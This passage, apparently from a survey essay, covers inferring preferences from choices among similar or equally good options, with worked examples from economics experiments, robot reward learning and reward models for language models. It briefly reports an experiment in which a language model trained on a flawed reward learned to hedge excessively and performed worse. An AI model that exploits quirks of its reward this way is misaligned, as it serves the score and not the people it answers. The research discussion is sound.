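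A seller could create such a split on purpose. Jehiel and Satpathy consider an online platform whose own brand includes a good product worth 4 and a bad one worth 0, each offered half the time. A competitor's product is worth 3, and shopping elsewhere is worth 2.5. If the platform hides the competitor's product whenever it offers the good one, a very sensitive shopper who keeps one value for the brand always buys the good product. She also buys the bad product a third of the times it is offered, even though she can see the competitor's. Her purchases from the brand are worth 3 on average, so she values the brand the same as the competitor's product. An analyst who assumed that her purchases reflect her preferences would conclude that the worthless product has some appeal.

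### An experiment with pooled feedback

The results about Alice are theorems, and they describe people only if people learn as she does. The best evidence on whether they do concerns an older idea, valuation equilibrium (Jehiel and Samet, 2007). In a valuation equilibrium, a person always chooses a category with the highest value, and each category's value equals the average payoff she gets when she chooses it. Alice's long-run values approach such an equilibrium as her sensitivity grows, provided they settle.

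Jehiel and Singh (2021), in *Multi-state choices with aggregate feedback on unfamiliar alternatives*, tested this idea with 235 participants, mostly students, over 70 rounds. In situation 1, participants chose whether to draw a ball from a blue urn or a red one. In situation 2, they chose between a green urn and a different red one. Black balls could earn money. Participants had good initial information about the blue urn (30% black) and the green urn (70% black), but none about the red ones. After each round they saw how the whole group had done with each colour, with the results for the two red urns combined. The instructions said that the red urns might differ.

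| Treatment | Black balls, red urn 1 | Black balls, red urn 2 | Best choices (situations 1, 2) | Valuation equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | Red, red | Red, green |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | Red, green | Red, red |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | Blue, red | Blue, green |

In treatment 1, for example, someone with a single value for "red" will put it between 40% and 80%, which is higher than blue's value. But even if everyone chose red in both situations, red's average would be only 60%, less than green's 70%. So people should choose green in situation 2 and miss the better red urn.

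By the final rounds, the most common choice matched the valuation equilibrium in both situations of all three treatments. Only situation 2 really tests the theory, because in situation 1 the equilibrium choice is also the best one. Even so, about 40% of participants in treatment 3 still chose red in situation 1, against the equilibrium prediction. When Jehiel and Singh reported the two red urns separately to other groups, with the payoffs of treatments 1 and 2, choices moved towards the best ones, but only 49% chose the better red urn in situation 2 with the payoffs of treatment 1.

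A careful participant could have partly distinguished between the red urns by counting how many people had chosen blue and green. Jehiel and Singh therefore compared a model that learns a single value for red with a Bayesian model that makes this inference. The single-value model fitted the choices better overall and for 83% of the participants. It also fitted better than several other versions of the Bayesian model, although a Bayesian model with a very different starting belief might do better.

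The experimenters pooled the feedback themselves, so the results show how people handle pooled information, but not whether they would pool it on their own. Participants also learned from the whole group's results, whereas Alice learns only from her own. Each treatment had a strict ranking as its equilibrium, so the experiment doesn't test lasting indifference or cycling. The wine example suggests that experimenters could test indifference by letting people learn from their own choices, raising the payoff of options that appear alone, and checking whether choices between the other options move towards an even split.

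## Learning rewards from choices among similar or equally good options

Engineers who build robots and chatbots also infer preferences from choices. They watch what people do, or ask people which of two answers they prefer, and then fit a reward model that scores each outcome. They train the machine to produce outcomes with high scores, so if they misread the choices, the machine will produce outcomes people don't want.

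### Paths that crowd together

Roboticists mostly use the Luce model, which they call the Boltzmann model. In this model, a person takes a path with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the path's reward. To infer the reward, an engineer lists possible reward functions, calculates how probable each one makes the observed path, and updates the probability of each function by Bayes' rule.

The red bus/blue bus problem also arises in reward learning. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) describes two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers the left path's predicted share from 50% to 25%. A robot arm can reach a shelf along a continuum of paths, so some regions will almost always contain more near-copies than others.

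Their solution starts from the attribute rule of Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, which treats an option as a bundle of attributes. The person picks one of the attributes on the menu, with probability proportional to its weight w, and then picks an option that has it. Write s(x, a) for how strongly option a shows attribute x, usually 0 or 1. Then

p(a, A) = sum over every attribute x of a: [w(x) / (sum of w(y) over every attribute y found in A)] × [s(x, a) / (sum of s(x, b) over every b in A)]

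For example, if "train" has a weight of 1, "bus" 0.6 and each colour 0.4, the commuter chooses evenly between the train and the red bus when the blue bus isn't running. When both buses run, the weights add up to 2.4, so the train gets 1/2.4 = 42%. Each bus gets the 0.4 for its colour plus half of the 0.6 for "bus", which makes 0.7/2.4 = 29%. If the options share no attributes, the rule reduces to the Luce model. Unlike elimination by aspects, it draws only one attribute, and an attribute that every option shares still counts.

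Bobu and colleagues first treat a path's whole list of features, such as its length and its distance from the table, as a single attribute. Paths with identical features then share one option's probability. Since continuous features are rarely identical, they replace "same or different" with a graded similarity. In their model, called LESS,

p(path) is proportional to e^R(path) / crowding(path)

where a path's crowding is the sum of its similarities to all the available paths, including itself. Similarity is e^(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between two paths' features and σ sets how quickly similarity fades. (With a continuum of paths, the sum becomes an integral.) If the left path resembles none of the three on the right, LESS predicts:

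| Similarity among the right-hand paths | Crowding of each | Left path's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% |

LESS therefore needs no categories. But the engineer chooses the features, and the method sets σ from how the available paths are spread out, so people's choices don't affect which paths count as similar. Gul and colleagues wanted to determine similarity from those choices.

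Dividing by crowding also means that adding a poor option can increase the share of a dissimilar option. Suppose the comfortable bus has a weight of 4 and the train 1, so the bus gets 80% of trips. Now add a shabby bus with a weight of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 to the comfortable one. The train's share rises from 20% to 28%, because the shabby bus adds to the comfortable one's crowding but attracts few passengers itself. The pen experiment found the opposite: adding a worse pen led fewer people to choose the money.

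### Do people choose as LESS predicts?

Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction online. One group of 40 people chose between a left and a right path of equal length, and 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw the same two paths and two more on the right, and 41% went left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts 23% for the second group, and LESS predicts 47.5%.

This is closer to LESS, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The test that rejected the Boltzmann model (p ≈ 0.01) treated the 23% as exact, although it depends on the choices of only 40 people. If we allow for that uncertainty, p rises to about 0.08. The observed share also lies between the two predictions, and a nested logit with the right-hand paths in one nest would match it with an exponent of about 0.24.

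The choice of model affects how much an engineer learns from each path. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a person prefers left or right, with a weight of 4 for each path on the preferred side and 1 for each path on the other. There is one path on the left and there are three on the right:

| Observed path | Confidence in the matching preference, Boltzmann | Confidence, LESS with similarity 1 |
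|---|---|---|
| Left | 88% | 80% |
| One of the three on the right | 68% | 80% |

If people choose as LESS describes, an engineer who uses the Boltzmann model will draw too strong a conclusion from a choice of the isolated path and too weak a one from a choice among the crowded paths. Using LESS leads to mistakes if people instead choose as the Boltzmann model describes. In simulations with 1,200 sets of paths from each model, Bobu and colleagues found that inference was better on average when the engineer's model matched the one that had generated the paths.

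They then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In one task, people had to keep the mug away from a laptop. An arm could take too many paths to list, so the inference uses a random sample of alternatives. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model across samples of 10, 30 or 100 alternatives, but not across larger samples. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's paths, LESS was less consistent than the Boltzmann model. The experiment couldn't show which model was more accurate, because there was no known true reward to check the results against.

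### Options the person never considered

An engineer also has to assume which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she compared both will treat her purchase as evidence that she likes flashy packets, high prices and fewer peanuts.

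The assumed set can be too small, too large, or partly different from the real one. Freedman and colleagues simulated each case in small grid worlds where the robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They measured regret, the reward lost by acting on an inference from the wrong set instead of the right one:

| Assumed set compared with the real one | Best option in both sets | Best option only in the assumed set |
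|---|---|---|
| Too small | 0.04 | Impossible |
| Too large | −0.04 | 0.228 |
| Overlapping | −0.001 | 2.059 |

The two errors in the first column, assuming a set that is too small and assuming one that is too large, cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the assumed set and the real one turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is then zero, provided each pair of sets is as likely as the swapped pair.

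The largest figure comes from cases where the person has only bad options and the assumed set may contain only better ones. For example, someone must choose between two long paths through lava and takes the slightly less bad one. If every other path in the assumed set is shorter and has less lava, an observer would infer that she likes long paths and lava. Such large errors are rare. The median regret was zero in every class, and one of the 24 cases in the worst class accounts for half of that class's average regret.

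A category that removes options before the choice can cause this kind of error. In a separate simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a path that avoided both the goal and the lava would have been better. The engineer assumed the person had considered that path too, and the resulting regret was 0.67. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt. But a larger set can contain more near-copies, which brings back the Boltzmann model's crowding problem.

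How much does a wrong model of the chooser matter in general? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give two answers. When actions are continuous, one can construct a person whose behaviour differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes, yet whose inferred reward is badly wrong. Such a person has to deviate at exactly the actions in the data. If behaviour responds smoothly enough to rewards, there is a guarantee:

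expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × distance between the true and assumed choice probabilities

The distance is the one Pukdee and colleagues use for pairs, extended to more options. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value.

The error can still be large under this guarantee. The commuter who values the train and both buses equally, but takes them 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, is at a distance of only 0.059 from the Luce model's prediction of a third each. If the train's utility can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.69 above the buses', c is 2/9 and the bound is 0.53. The fitted model gives the train twice its true weight, so the actual squared error is 0.48.

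### When equally good answers get different scores

LESS deals with similar options, but a different problem arises when options are equally good, whether or not they are alike. Developers of language models usually fit Bradley–Terry scores to people's comparisons of answers, and those scores can depend on which pairs people compared. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

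Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that these scores are too fine. They give the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally good answers. The reward model Skywork V1 scored seven answers as follows:

| Answer | Won a title that year? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
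| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Cabal and Farah won the men's doubles together, and Strýcová and Hsieh won the women's doubles, but within each pair the partners' scores differ by several points. Training can amplify such gaps, because common algorithms subtract the average score of a batch and may also divide by the spread. When they do both, scores of 5.01, 5.00 and 4.99 become 1, 0 and −1, and so do scores of 9, 5 and 1.

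Viswanathan and colleagues assume that each prompt has a finite number of classes of equally good answers. They propose two measures, each with a tolerance ε below which a difference in scores counts as a tie:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than ε.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other.

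With Simona Halep, who won the women's singles, the example has six right answers and two wrong ones, which make 12 unequal pairs and 16 equal ones. Another reward model, ArmoRM, correctly separates 7 of the 12 unequal pairs and ties only 3 of the 16 equal ones.

Existing benchmarks mostly test reward models as if each prompt had one best answer, so they measure little besides how well a model tells better answers from worse ones. The top reward models agree with human annotators on 94% of the cases in RewardBench, a popular benchmark, and 84% in its successor, RewardBench 2. A model could score 100% on such a benchmark and still give equally good answers very different rewards.

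### Why raw scores reach a ceiling of 5/6

Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and right answers score one unit higher on average. Each answer's score also includes noise, spread evenly between −½ and +½. Every right answer then ranks above every wrong one.

1. Two answers from the same class differ only by their noise. The chance that they are more than ε apart is (1 − ε)², so specificity is 1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε².
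2. A right answer beats a wrong one by one unit plus the difference in their noise. The chance that this margin is ε or less is ε²/2, so discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2.
3. The average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε². It peaks at ε = 2/3, where it equals 5/6.

| Tolerance | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
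| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

A cut-off halfway between the two class averages does better. If every answer above it gets 1 and every other answer gets 0, both measures reach 100%.

The ceiling depends on the amount of noise, which here is as large as it can be without mixing up the classes. If the noise were half as wide, the scores of equal answers would differ by at most half a unit and those of unequal answers by at least that much, so a tolerance of ½ would make the raw scores perfect too. The comparison also favours the cut-off by placing it exactly right. With bell-shaped noise, Viswanathan and colleagues prove that an ideal cut-off still beats the raw scores at every tolerance below one unit, but its advantage can be as small as about one percentage point, and it shrinks to zero as the noise does.

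### Finding the classes with dropout

In practice nobody knows where the classes begin and end. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them without retraining the reward model:

1. They score each answer four times, randomly switching off 2% of the network each time. This is called dropout, and the spread of the four scores estimates their noise.
2. For each pair of answers, they calculate the probability that the true scores are less than Δ apart, assuming bell-shaped noise.
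3. They merge answers into clusters in which every pair has a probability above p*.
4. They rank the clusters by average score and replace the scores with 1, 2, 3 and so on.

For Skywork, they set Δ to 10 points and p* to 0.8 after trying the method on 13 handwritten prompts. If each score in the Wimbledon table has a spread of 2 points, two answers can share a cluster when their scores are less than about 7.6 apart. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh then form one cluster and receive a reward of 2, while Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis form the other and receive a reward of 1. The method removes the differences among the top three, but it also gives Cabal and Farah, who won, the same reward as Sock and Hingis, who won nothing.

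Noisier scores produce fewer ties, because the method counts a pair as tied only if the two scores are probably close, not just hard to separate. If the spread were 10 points instead of 2, even two identical scores would have only a 52% chance of being within Δ, and the method would not count them as tied.

The researchers tested it on the part of RewardBench 2 that contains prompts with several right answers. They treated all the right answers to a prompt as equally good and all the wrong ones as equally bad, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread in scores:

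| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw to clustered | Specificity, raw to clustered | Every right answer above every wrong one, raw to clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% to 97.4% | 42.4% to 52.5% | 99.0% to 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% to 96.0% | 45.2% to 50.4% | 88.2% to 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% to 82.6% | 41.4% to 78.5% | 83.3% to 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% to 85.4% | 35.4% to 56.0% | 68.6% to 36.3% |

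The average of the first two measures rises for all four models. But after clustering, many more prompts have at least one wrong answer level with or above a right one, as shown in the last column, which is part of the benchmark's own score. The gain for Skywork V1 is also uncertain. Its clustered average is 74.9% in the main results but 70.9% in an appendix, under settings marked as the same. The appendix figure is almost identical to the raw average of 70.8%.

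### Does training improve?

Viswanathan and colleagues first built a test case with a known flaw. They trained reward models on comparisons in which 80% or 90% of the pairs rewarded following instructions, and the rest rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" when both answers were equally correct. With the 80–20 mixture and raw scores, the language model learned to follow instructions but then began to hedge excessively and did worse at the task. With clustered scores, it hedged less and kept most of its performance.

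They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the four real reward models, on three tests of mathematics and instruction following. They used two strengths of a penalty for drifting from the original model, which makes 24 comparisons. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of these, and they count none of the other 14 as a clear loss. These are the percentages on the harder mathematics test, where the original model scored 47.2%:

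| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

The fall from 51.6% to 33.4% doesn't count as a loss because the standard deviation across the three clustered runs was 28 points. In one of them, the trained model answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. Training on raw scores could fail in the same way, and with three runs per setting it is hard to tell how often either method does. The results for GRM are steadier and support clustering, but all the experiments used one base model and one training algorithm.

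### Should rewards come in grades?

The case for discrete rewards has three steps:

1. People can perceive only a finite number of grades of answer.
2. If two answers have the same grade, any difference between their scores is an artefact.
3. Reward models should therefore give answers of the same grade the same score.

People plausibly can't perceive arbitrarily small differences, but this doesn't imply that they sort options into grades. Suppose readers prefer shorter summaries but can't notice a difference of fewer than 20 words. They will find summaries of 100 and 115 words equally good, and likewise 115 and 130, yet prefer 100 words to 130. No single set of grades or discrete scores fits all three judgements, but a 20-word tolerance does.

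Even if each person uses only a few grades, their combined judgments can distinguish many more. If 100 teachers each mark essays only "pass" or "fail" but have different standards, the number of passes can distinguish 101 levels of quality. The assumption that people share a few grades suits questions with checkable answers, like the one about Wimbledon, better than essays.

The claim that differences within a grade are artefacts may not always hold. A tie between two answers can mean that they are equally good, as the funds were for Ben, or that nobody noticed the difference, as with Ann and the fees.

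Suppose two programs pass the same tests, but one has a security flaw. If 10% of raters spot the flaw and the rest toss a coin, the safe program will win 55% of comparisons. A hedged answer will also win 55% against an equally sound unhedged one if 10% of raters always favour hedging and the rest toss a coin. The Bradley–Terry model gives a score gap of 0.2 in both cases, although the security flaw matters to everyone who runs the program and the hedging is a matter of style. A method that uses only the scores and their noise cannot reliably keep the first gap and remove the second.

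The researchers designed the hedging experiment so that a minority of comparisons rewarded something unwanted, so they knew which behavior should be suppressed. If those comparisons had instead rewarded avoiding a rare danger, clustering might have suppressed that behavior too. Developers could find out what a tie means by using the test proposed for Ann and Ben, which is to point out the difference between the options to raters and ask them again.

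Viswanathan and colleagues can reply that some differences are irrelevant to the question. For someone who asks for a Wimbledon winner, Djokovic is no better an answer than Farah. But they also count differences that come from personal context as artefacts, which is harder to accept for an assistant that serves one person. If that person likes short answers, the assistant has a reason to give her short answers, even if other people's preferences average out.

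Even if people have grades and differences within them are artefacts, a developer still has to find the boundaries. A cut-off through the middle of a grade separates half of all equally good pairs, and each of those pairs then differs by a full unit. Under the uniform noise above, the average squared difference between equally good answers rises from 1/6 to 1/2, so a badly placed boundary is worse than none. Replacing scores with ranks also discards the distances between clusters. Three clusters with average scores of 30, 15 and −60 would receive 3, 2 and 1, although the last may contain answers that are far worse than mediocre.

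### When two-way answers beat graded ones

Coarse data can also be better for recovering a ranking. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) studies comparisons in which people say which item they prefer and how strongly, with no ties allowed. One simple method counts a slight preference for A as +1, a strong one as +2, and preferences for B as −1 and −2, then ranks A first if the total is positive. Another ignores strength and counts every answer as +1 or −1.

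Xu and colleagues prove that, in their model, ignoring strength gives fewer wrong rankings once there are enough comparisons. Write γ for the true difference between the items and k for the answer, which is positive if the person prefers A. The probability of answer k is proportional to

e^(φ(γ) + ψ(k)) if k is positive, and e^(−φ(γ) + ψ(k)) if it is negative

where φ increases with γ, and ψ depends only on the strength of the answer. Among people who prefer A, the term φ(γ) is therefore the same for slight and strong preferences and cancels out. The share who prefer A strongly is the same whether A is much better or barely better. Strength then carries no information about the ranking, and counting it only adds noise.

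For example, suppose 60% of people prefer A and half of the preferences on each side are strong. The two-way count has an average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.96, and the graded count has an average of 0.3 and a variance of 2.41. Reliability depends on the squared average divided by the variance, which is 0.042 for the two-way count and 0.037 for the graded one. The graded count therefore needs about 12% more comparisons to be equally reliable. The difference is larger when a few answers are extreme. With five levels of strength and the least favourable mixture of them, the graded count needs 83% more comparisons.

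The result reverses if strength depends even moderately on how good the items are. Suppose 60% of people still prefer A, but 60% of them prefer it strongly, compared with 40% of those who prefer B. The graded count now has an average of 0.4 and a variance of 2.4, and the two-way count needs 60% more comparisons than the graded count.

Xu and colleagues support their model with basketball margins, film ratings and ratings of chatbot answers, where large differences are less common than small ones. But large differences could be rare overall and still be more common between unequal items than between similar ones, as when a strong basketball team plays a weak one. Before discarding ratings of preference strength, a developer should check whether strong preferences are more common for pairs in which one item nearly always wins.

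## Where the category assumption fails

A category model usually assumes that a person's categories stay the same, that the options within a category compete in fixed proportions, and that two options either belong together or don't. Analysts also expect the model to bring them closer to what the person wants. Any of these claims can fail on its own, and each failure distorts the inferred preferences differently.

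### Categories that move with the reference point

People group the same things differently depending on what they have in mind. *Choice with Endogenous Categorization* (Ellis and Masatlioglu, 2021) cites research in which people grouped ice cream with cookies as desserts, but with hot dogs as snacks for the pool.

In their model, a reference point r, such as the usual glass of wine at a bar, sorts the options into categories. Each category k has its own utility function U_k. If x falls in category k and y in category l, the person likes x at least as much as y when

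U_k(x, given r) ≥ U_l(y, given r)

Moving the reference point can put an option in a different category and can change how options in different categories compare, but it can't change how options within a given category rank against each other. Several well-known models have this structure. In one model of loss aversion, for example, an option's category depends on which of its attributes are gains and which are losses relative to the reference point, and losses get extra weight.

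Another special case is a 2013 model of salience by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, which sorts options by the attribute that stands out most. If an option has x of an attribute and the reference point has r, one measure of how much it stands out is |x − r| / (x + r). Suppose a drinker gives a weight of 0.6 to whichever of quality and price stands out and 0.4 to the other. She chooses between a good wine (quality 8, $8) and the house wine (quality 6, $6) at two bars:

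| Usual glass at the bar | What stands out for both wines | Value of the good wine | Value of the house wine | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 4, $7 | Quality | 1.6 | 1.2 | Good wine |
| Quality 7, $4 | Price | −1.6 | −1.2 | House wine |

Her choice reverses although the wines and their prices are the same. An analyst who watches her only at the first bar will conclude that a point of quality is worth at least $1 to her, and one who watches her only at the second will conclude that it is worth at most $1. A point is worth $1.50 to her when quality stands out and 67 cents when price does, so no single figure describes how much she values quality.

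The analyst could discover this by asking how much more she would pay for a slightly better glass, and asking again as the reference point changes. Her answer should stay at $1.50 and then drop abruptly to 67 cents. A gradual decline would count against the model, which doesn't allow the trade-off within a category to vary with the reference point. Ellis and Masatlioglu prove that these local trade-offs identify the categories if the trade-offs between attributes always differ from one category to another. If two categories have the same trade-offs, the analyst has to look for a sudden jump in value at the boundary instead.

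Three choices can sometimes reveal the problem even if the reference point never moves. In another of their examples, a regular at a wine bar makes these choices when the bartender varies the prices:

- French Syrah at $8 over Australian Shiraz at $2
- water at $2 over the Syrah at $10
- the Shiraz at $10 over water at $8

Suppose the value of each offer were a number for the drink plus a number for the price. If we add the first two comparisons and cancel whatever appears on both sides, she should choose water at $8 over Shiraz at $10, but she chooses the Shiraz. The salience model allows this because quality stands out for some of the offers and price for others.

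Categories that change with the menu are also harder to recover from choices on different menus. In the salience model, the reference point is the average of the available options, so adding an expensive wine can change what stands out about the others. If the odds of choosing one of the original wines over another then change, the two may belong in different categories, or the new wine may have moved the boundary between them. An analyst could separate these explanations by keeping the reference point fixed, for example by adding two wines whose average matches that of the original menu.

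### Treat or staple?

Sometimes a person categorizes the whole purchase rather than the individual options. In *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2025) describe a shopper who may think of buying jam as "a treat" or as "a staple". She concentrates on quality and neglects the price if the purchase reminds her of past treats, but concentrates on the price if it reminds her of routine shopping.

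Each category has a frequency F, which is higher if she has used it often and recently, and a distance d, which measures how far the current situation is from a typical one in that category. The probability that she uses category c is

e^(λ × F_c × (1 − d_c)) / (sum of the same expression over every category)

where λ determines how strongly frequency and similarity affect the result. The formula is the Luce model again, but applied to ways of seeing the choice.

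Suppose a fancy jam would give her pleasure worth $2 more than an ordinary one but costs $3 more. She chooses it if she classes it as a treat, because she then ignores the price. If she classes it as a staple, she gives price full weight and quality half weight, so it comes out $2 worse than the ordinary jam (1 − 3 = −2). If she gave both full weight, it would be $1 worse.

Now set λ at 1. On a supermarket shelf, "staple" has a distance of 0 and "treat" a distance of 0.5. In a gift shop the distances are the other way round. Two shoppers have the same income and enjoy jam equally, but one has spent years on a tight budget:

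| Shopper | Frequency of "staple" | Frequency of "treat" | Buys the fancy jam in the supermarket | Buys it in the gift shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable past | 3 | 2 | 12% | 62% |
| Tight budgets in the past | 8 | 2 | Under 1% | 12% |

The first shopper usually buys the ordinary jam in the supermarket and the fancy one in the gift shop. An analyst who fits the Luce model to her choices in each shop would give the fancy jam 0.14 times the weight of the ordinary one in the supermarket and 1.6 times its weight in the gift shop, although the jams, their prices and the shopper's enjoyment of them are the same in both. The analyst would also conclude that the second shopper likes fancy jam less than the first shopper does or has less money, and neither is true. Dividing the jams into nests wouldn't help, because each jam is a treat on some occasions and a staple on others.

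To detect this, an analyst could offer the same jams at the same prices in both settings and ask people how closely each setting resembles their past purchases. The answers should predict who switches. Bordalo and colleagues also suggest changing people's experiences experimentally. Their model predicts that valuations will form separate clusters, one for each way of seeing the problem, whereas random error around a single valuation would produce one cluster.

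They cite earlier experiments that found separate clusters of answers to probability problems, where a change of wording moved people from one answer to another. For shopping, they mostly show that the model can explain known patterns, such as the strong price sensitivity of people who have been poor. Differences in taste or current wealth could also explain some of these, so a direct test on purchases would be more convincing.

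### Bad options that help good ones

Adding an option to a nest should leave the odds between the existing members unchanged, but the attraction and compromise effects can break this rule. In the attraction effect, the new option (the decoy) draws people to an existing option that is better in every respect. In the compromise effect, the new option makes an existing option the middle of the range, which draws people to it.

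In the pen experiment described earlier, the attraction effect was 10 percentage points. Simonson and Tversky also tested the compromise effect. People split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When a third, expensive camera was available, 22% chose the cheap one, 57% the mid-priced one and 21% the expensive one.

The attraction effect does not appear reliably, however. In 2014, Yang and Lynn reported a clear effect in only about one in eight of their roughly 90 attempts. Frederick, Lee and Baskin found in the same year that the effect was common when they described options in numbers but rare when people saw pictures or experienced the options. A decoy that works in a questionnaire may therefore not work in a shop.

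When the effects do occur, most category models can explain them only under particular groupings. The table considers effects strong enough to raise the share of an existing option, as in both experiments:

| Model | New option shares a category with the option it helps, rival outside | All three options in one category |
|---|---|---|
| Nested logit, exponents up to 1 | No | No |
| Nested logit, exponents above 1 | Yes | No |
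| Nested stochastic choice | Yes | No |
| Sudano's stochastic choice with categorization | No | Yes |
| Elimination by aspects | No | No |
| Aguiar's random categorization | No | No |

As with the pens, nested logit can match the camera figures only with an exponent far above the usual limit of 1, here about 4. Categorize-then-choose can also produce a reversal, but it predicts definite choices rather than shares. Cross-nested logit can match almost any figures, including these.

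An analyst who fits the Luce model to the three-camera menu alone will give the mid-priced camera 2.6 times the weight of the cheap one. If she fits it to the two-camera menu instead, she will give them equal weights. She needs data from both menus to notice the difference, and ideally from a third menu that adds a decoy beside the cheap camera. If that decoy moves choices towards the cheap camera, people's choices depend on each option's neighbours, and neither set of weights is a stable measure of what they like.

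### Similarity by degrees

The models with strict nests put two options either in the same nest or in different ones. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, instead let similarity vary continuously. They assume that people struggle to add up advantages and disadvantages, so two options are easy to compare if they differ little beyond the better one's overall advantage.

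Suppose the value of an option is the sum of the values of its attributes. The ease of comparing x and y then depends on the ratio

r = |difference in total value| / (sum of the differences on each attribute, ignoring their signs)

If x is better on one attribute and no worse on any other, the two sums are the same and r is 1. If x has large advantages and almost equally large disadvantages, r is close to 0. The probability of choosing the better option is

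1 − κ − (0.5 − κ) × (1 − r)^γ

where κ is the error rate when there is no trade-off, and γ determines how quickly choices become more accurate as r rises. In their simulations, Shubatt and Yang set κ at 0 and γ at 0.5.

Three of the phone plans in their paper show how this works. Plan 1 costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, plan 2 costs $32 plus $1.60, and plan 3 costs $10.95 plus $4.45. For someone who uses 11 gigabytes a month, plans 1 and 2 both save about the same amount compared with plan 3:

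| Comparison | Total saving | Sum of the separate differences | r | Chooses the cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 with plan 3 | $10.95 | $11.05 | 0.99 | 95% |
| Plan 2 with plan 3 | $10.30 | $52.40 | 0.20 | 55% |

Plans 1 and 3 have almost the same monthly fee, so the person only has to notice which charges less for data. To compare plans 2 and 3, she has to weigh a fee that is $21.05 higher against data charges that are $31.35 lower. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 95% implies a difference in utility about 14 times as large as the 55% does, although the savings differ by only 65 cents.

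### The commuter's pattern without categories

Graded similarity can imitate the commuter who chose the comfortable bus over the shabby one 80% of the time, but split evenly between the train and either bus. Take a traveller between two cities. She values the extra comfort of the better bus at $2.30, and it costs 20 cents more. The train saves her time worth $20 compared with either bus, costs $18.95 more than the shabby one and is no more comfortable. With the same settings as before, the model predicts:

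| Comparison | r | Chooses the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable bus with shabby bus | 0.84 | 80% |
| Comfortable bus with train | 0.03 | 51% |
| Train with shabby bus | 0.03 | 51% |

She has no category for buses. She compares every attribute of every option, but because of the trade-off between time and money, the difference in comfort has almost no effect on her choices. Her choices fail the loop test for Bradley–Terry scores, as the commuter's did, so failing that test doesn't prove that someone has categories.

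The difference matters for inferring preferences because the traveller's near tie comes from a difficult comparison between the train and each bus, which the commuter never made. An experimenter could tell them apart by making the train gradually more like the buses, reducing both its fare and its speed so that its total value stays the same. The traveller's choices should become steadily more accurate, while the commuter's should change only if he starts to count the train as a kind of bus.

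He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study the general form of this idea. In their model, the probability of choosing i over j is an increasing function of

(utility of i − utility of j) / distance between i and j

Nested logit with exponents up to 1 fits this formula for choices between two options, with one distance for options in different nests and a shorter one for options in the same nest. Elimination by aspects fits it too, so for these choices both category models are special cases of graded similarity.

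An experiment by Tversky and Russo illustrates the model. Prison inmates judged which of two rectangles was larger. When one rectangle was slightly larger than another of similar shape, they chose correctly 85% of the time. When the smaller rectangle kept its area but had a different shape, they chose correctly 67% of the time. When they compared the two smaller rectangles with each other, they chose each equally often. Given that even split, Bradley–Terry scores would require 85% in both earlier cases.

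He and Natenzon prove that pairwise choices fit their model if and only if they satisfy moderate transitivity. If someone chooses a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time, her probability of choosing a over c must be higher than the smaller of those two probabilities, unless all three are equal. The rectangles pass because 67% is more than 50%. The commuter's choices narrowly fail. The commuter takes the comfortable bus over the shabby one 80% of the time and the shabby one over the train 50% of the time, so he would have to take the comfortable bus over the train more than 50% of the time, but he takes it exactly 50%. Since 51% would pass, and no finite set of choices can rule out such a small difference, this test can't distinguish strict categories from graded similarity in practice. It can still reject He and Natenzon's model, along with nested logit and elimination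 by aspects. For example, no distances between the options would explain someone choosing a over b 80% of the time and b over c 80% of the time, but a over c only 60% of the time.

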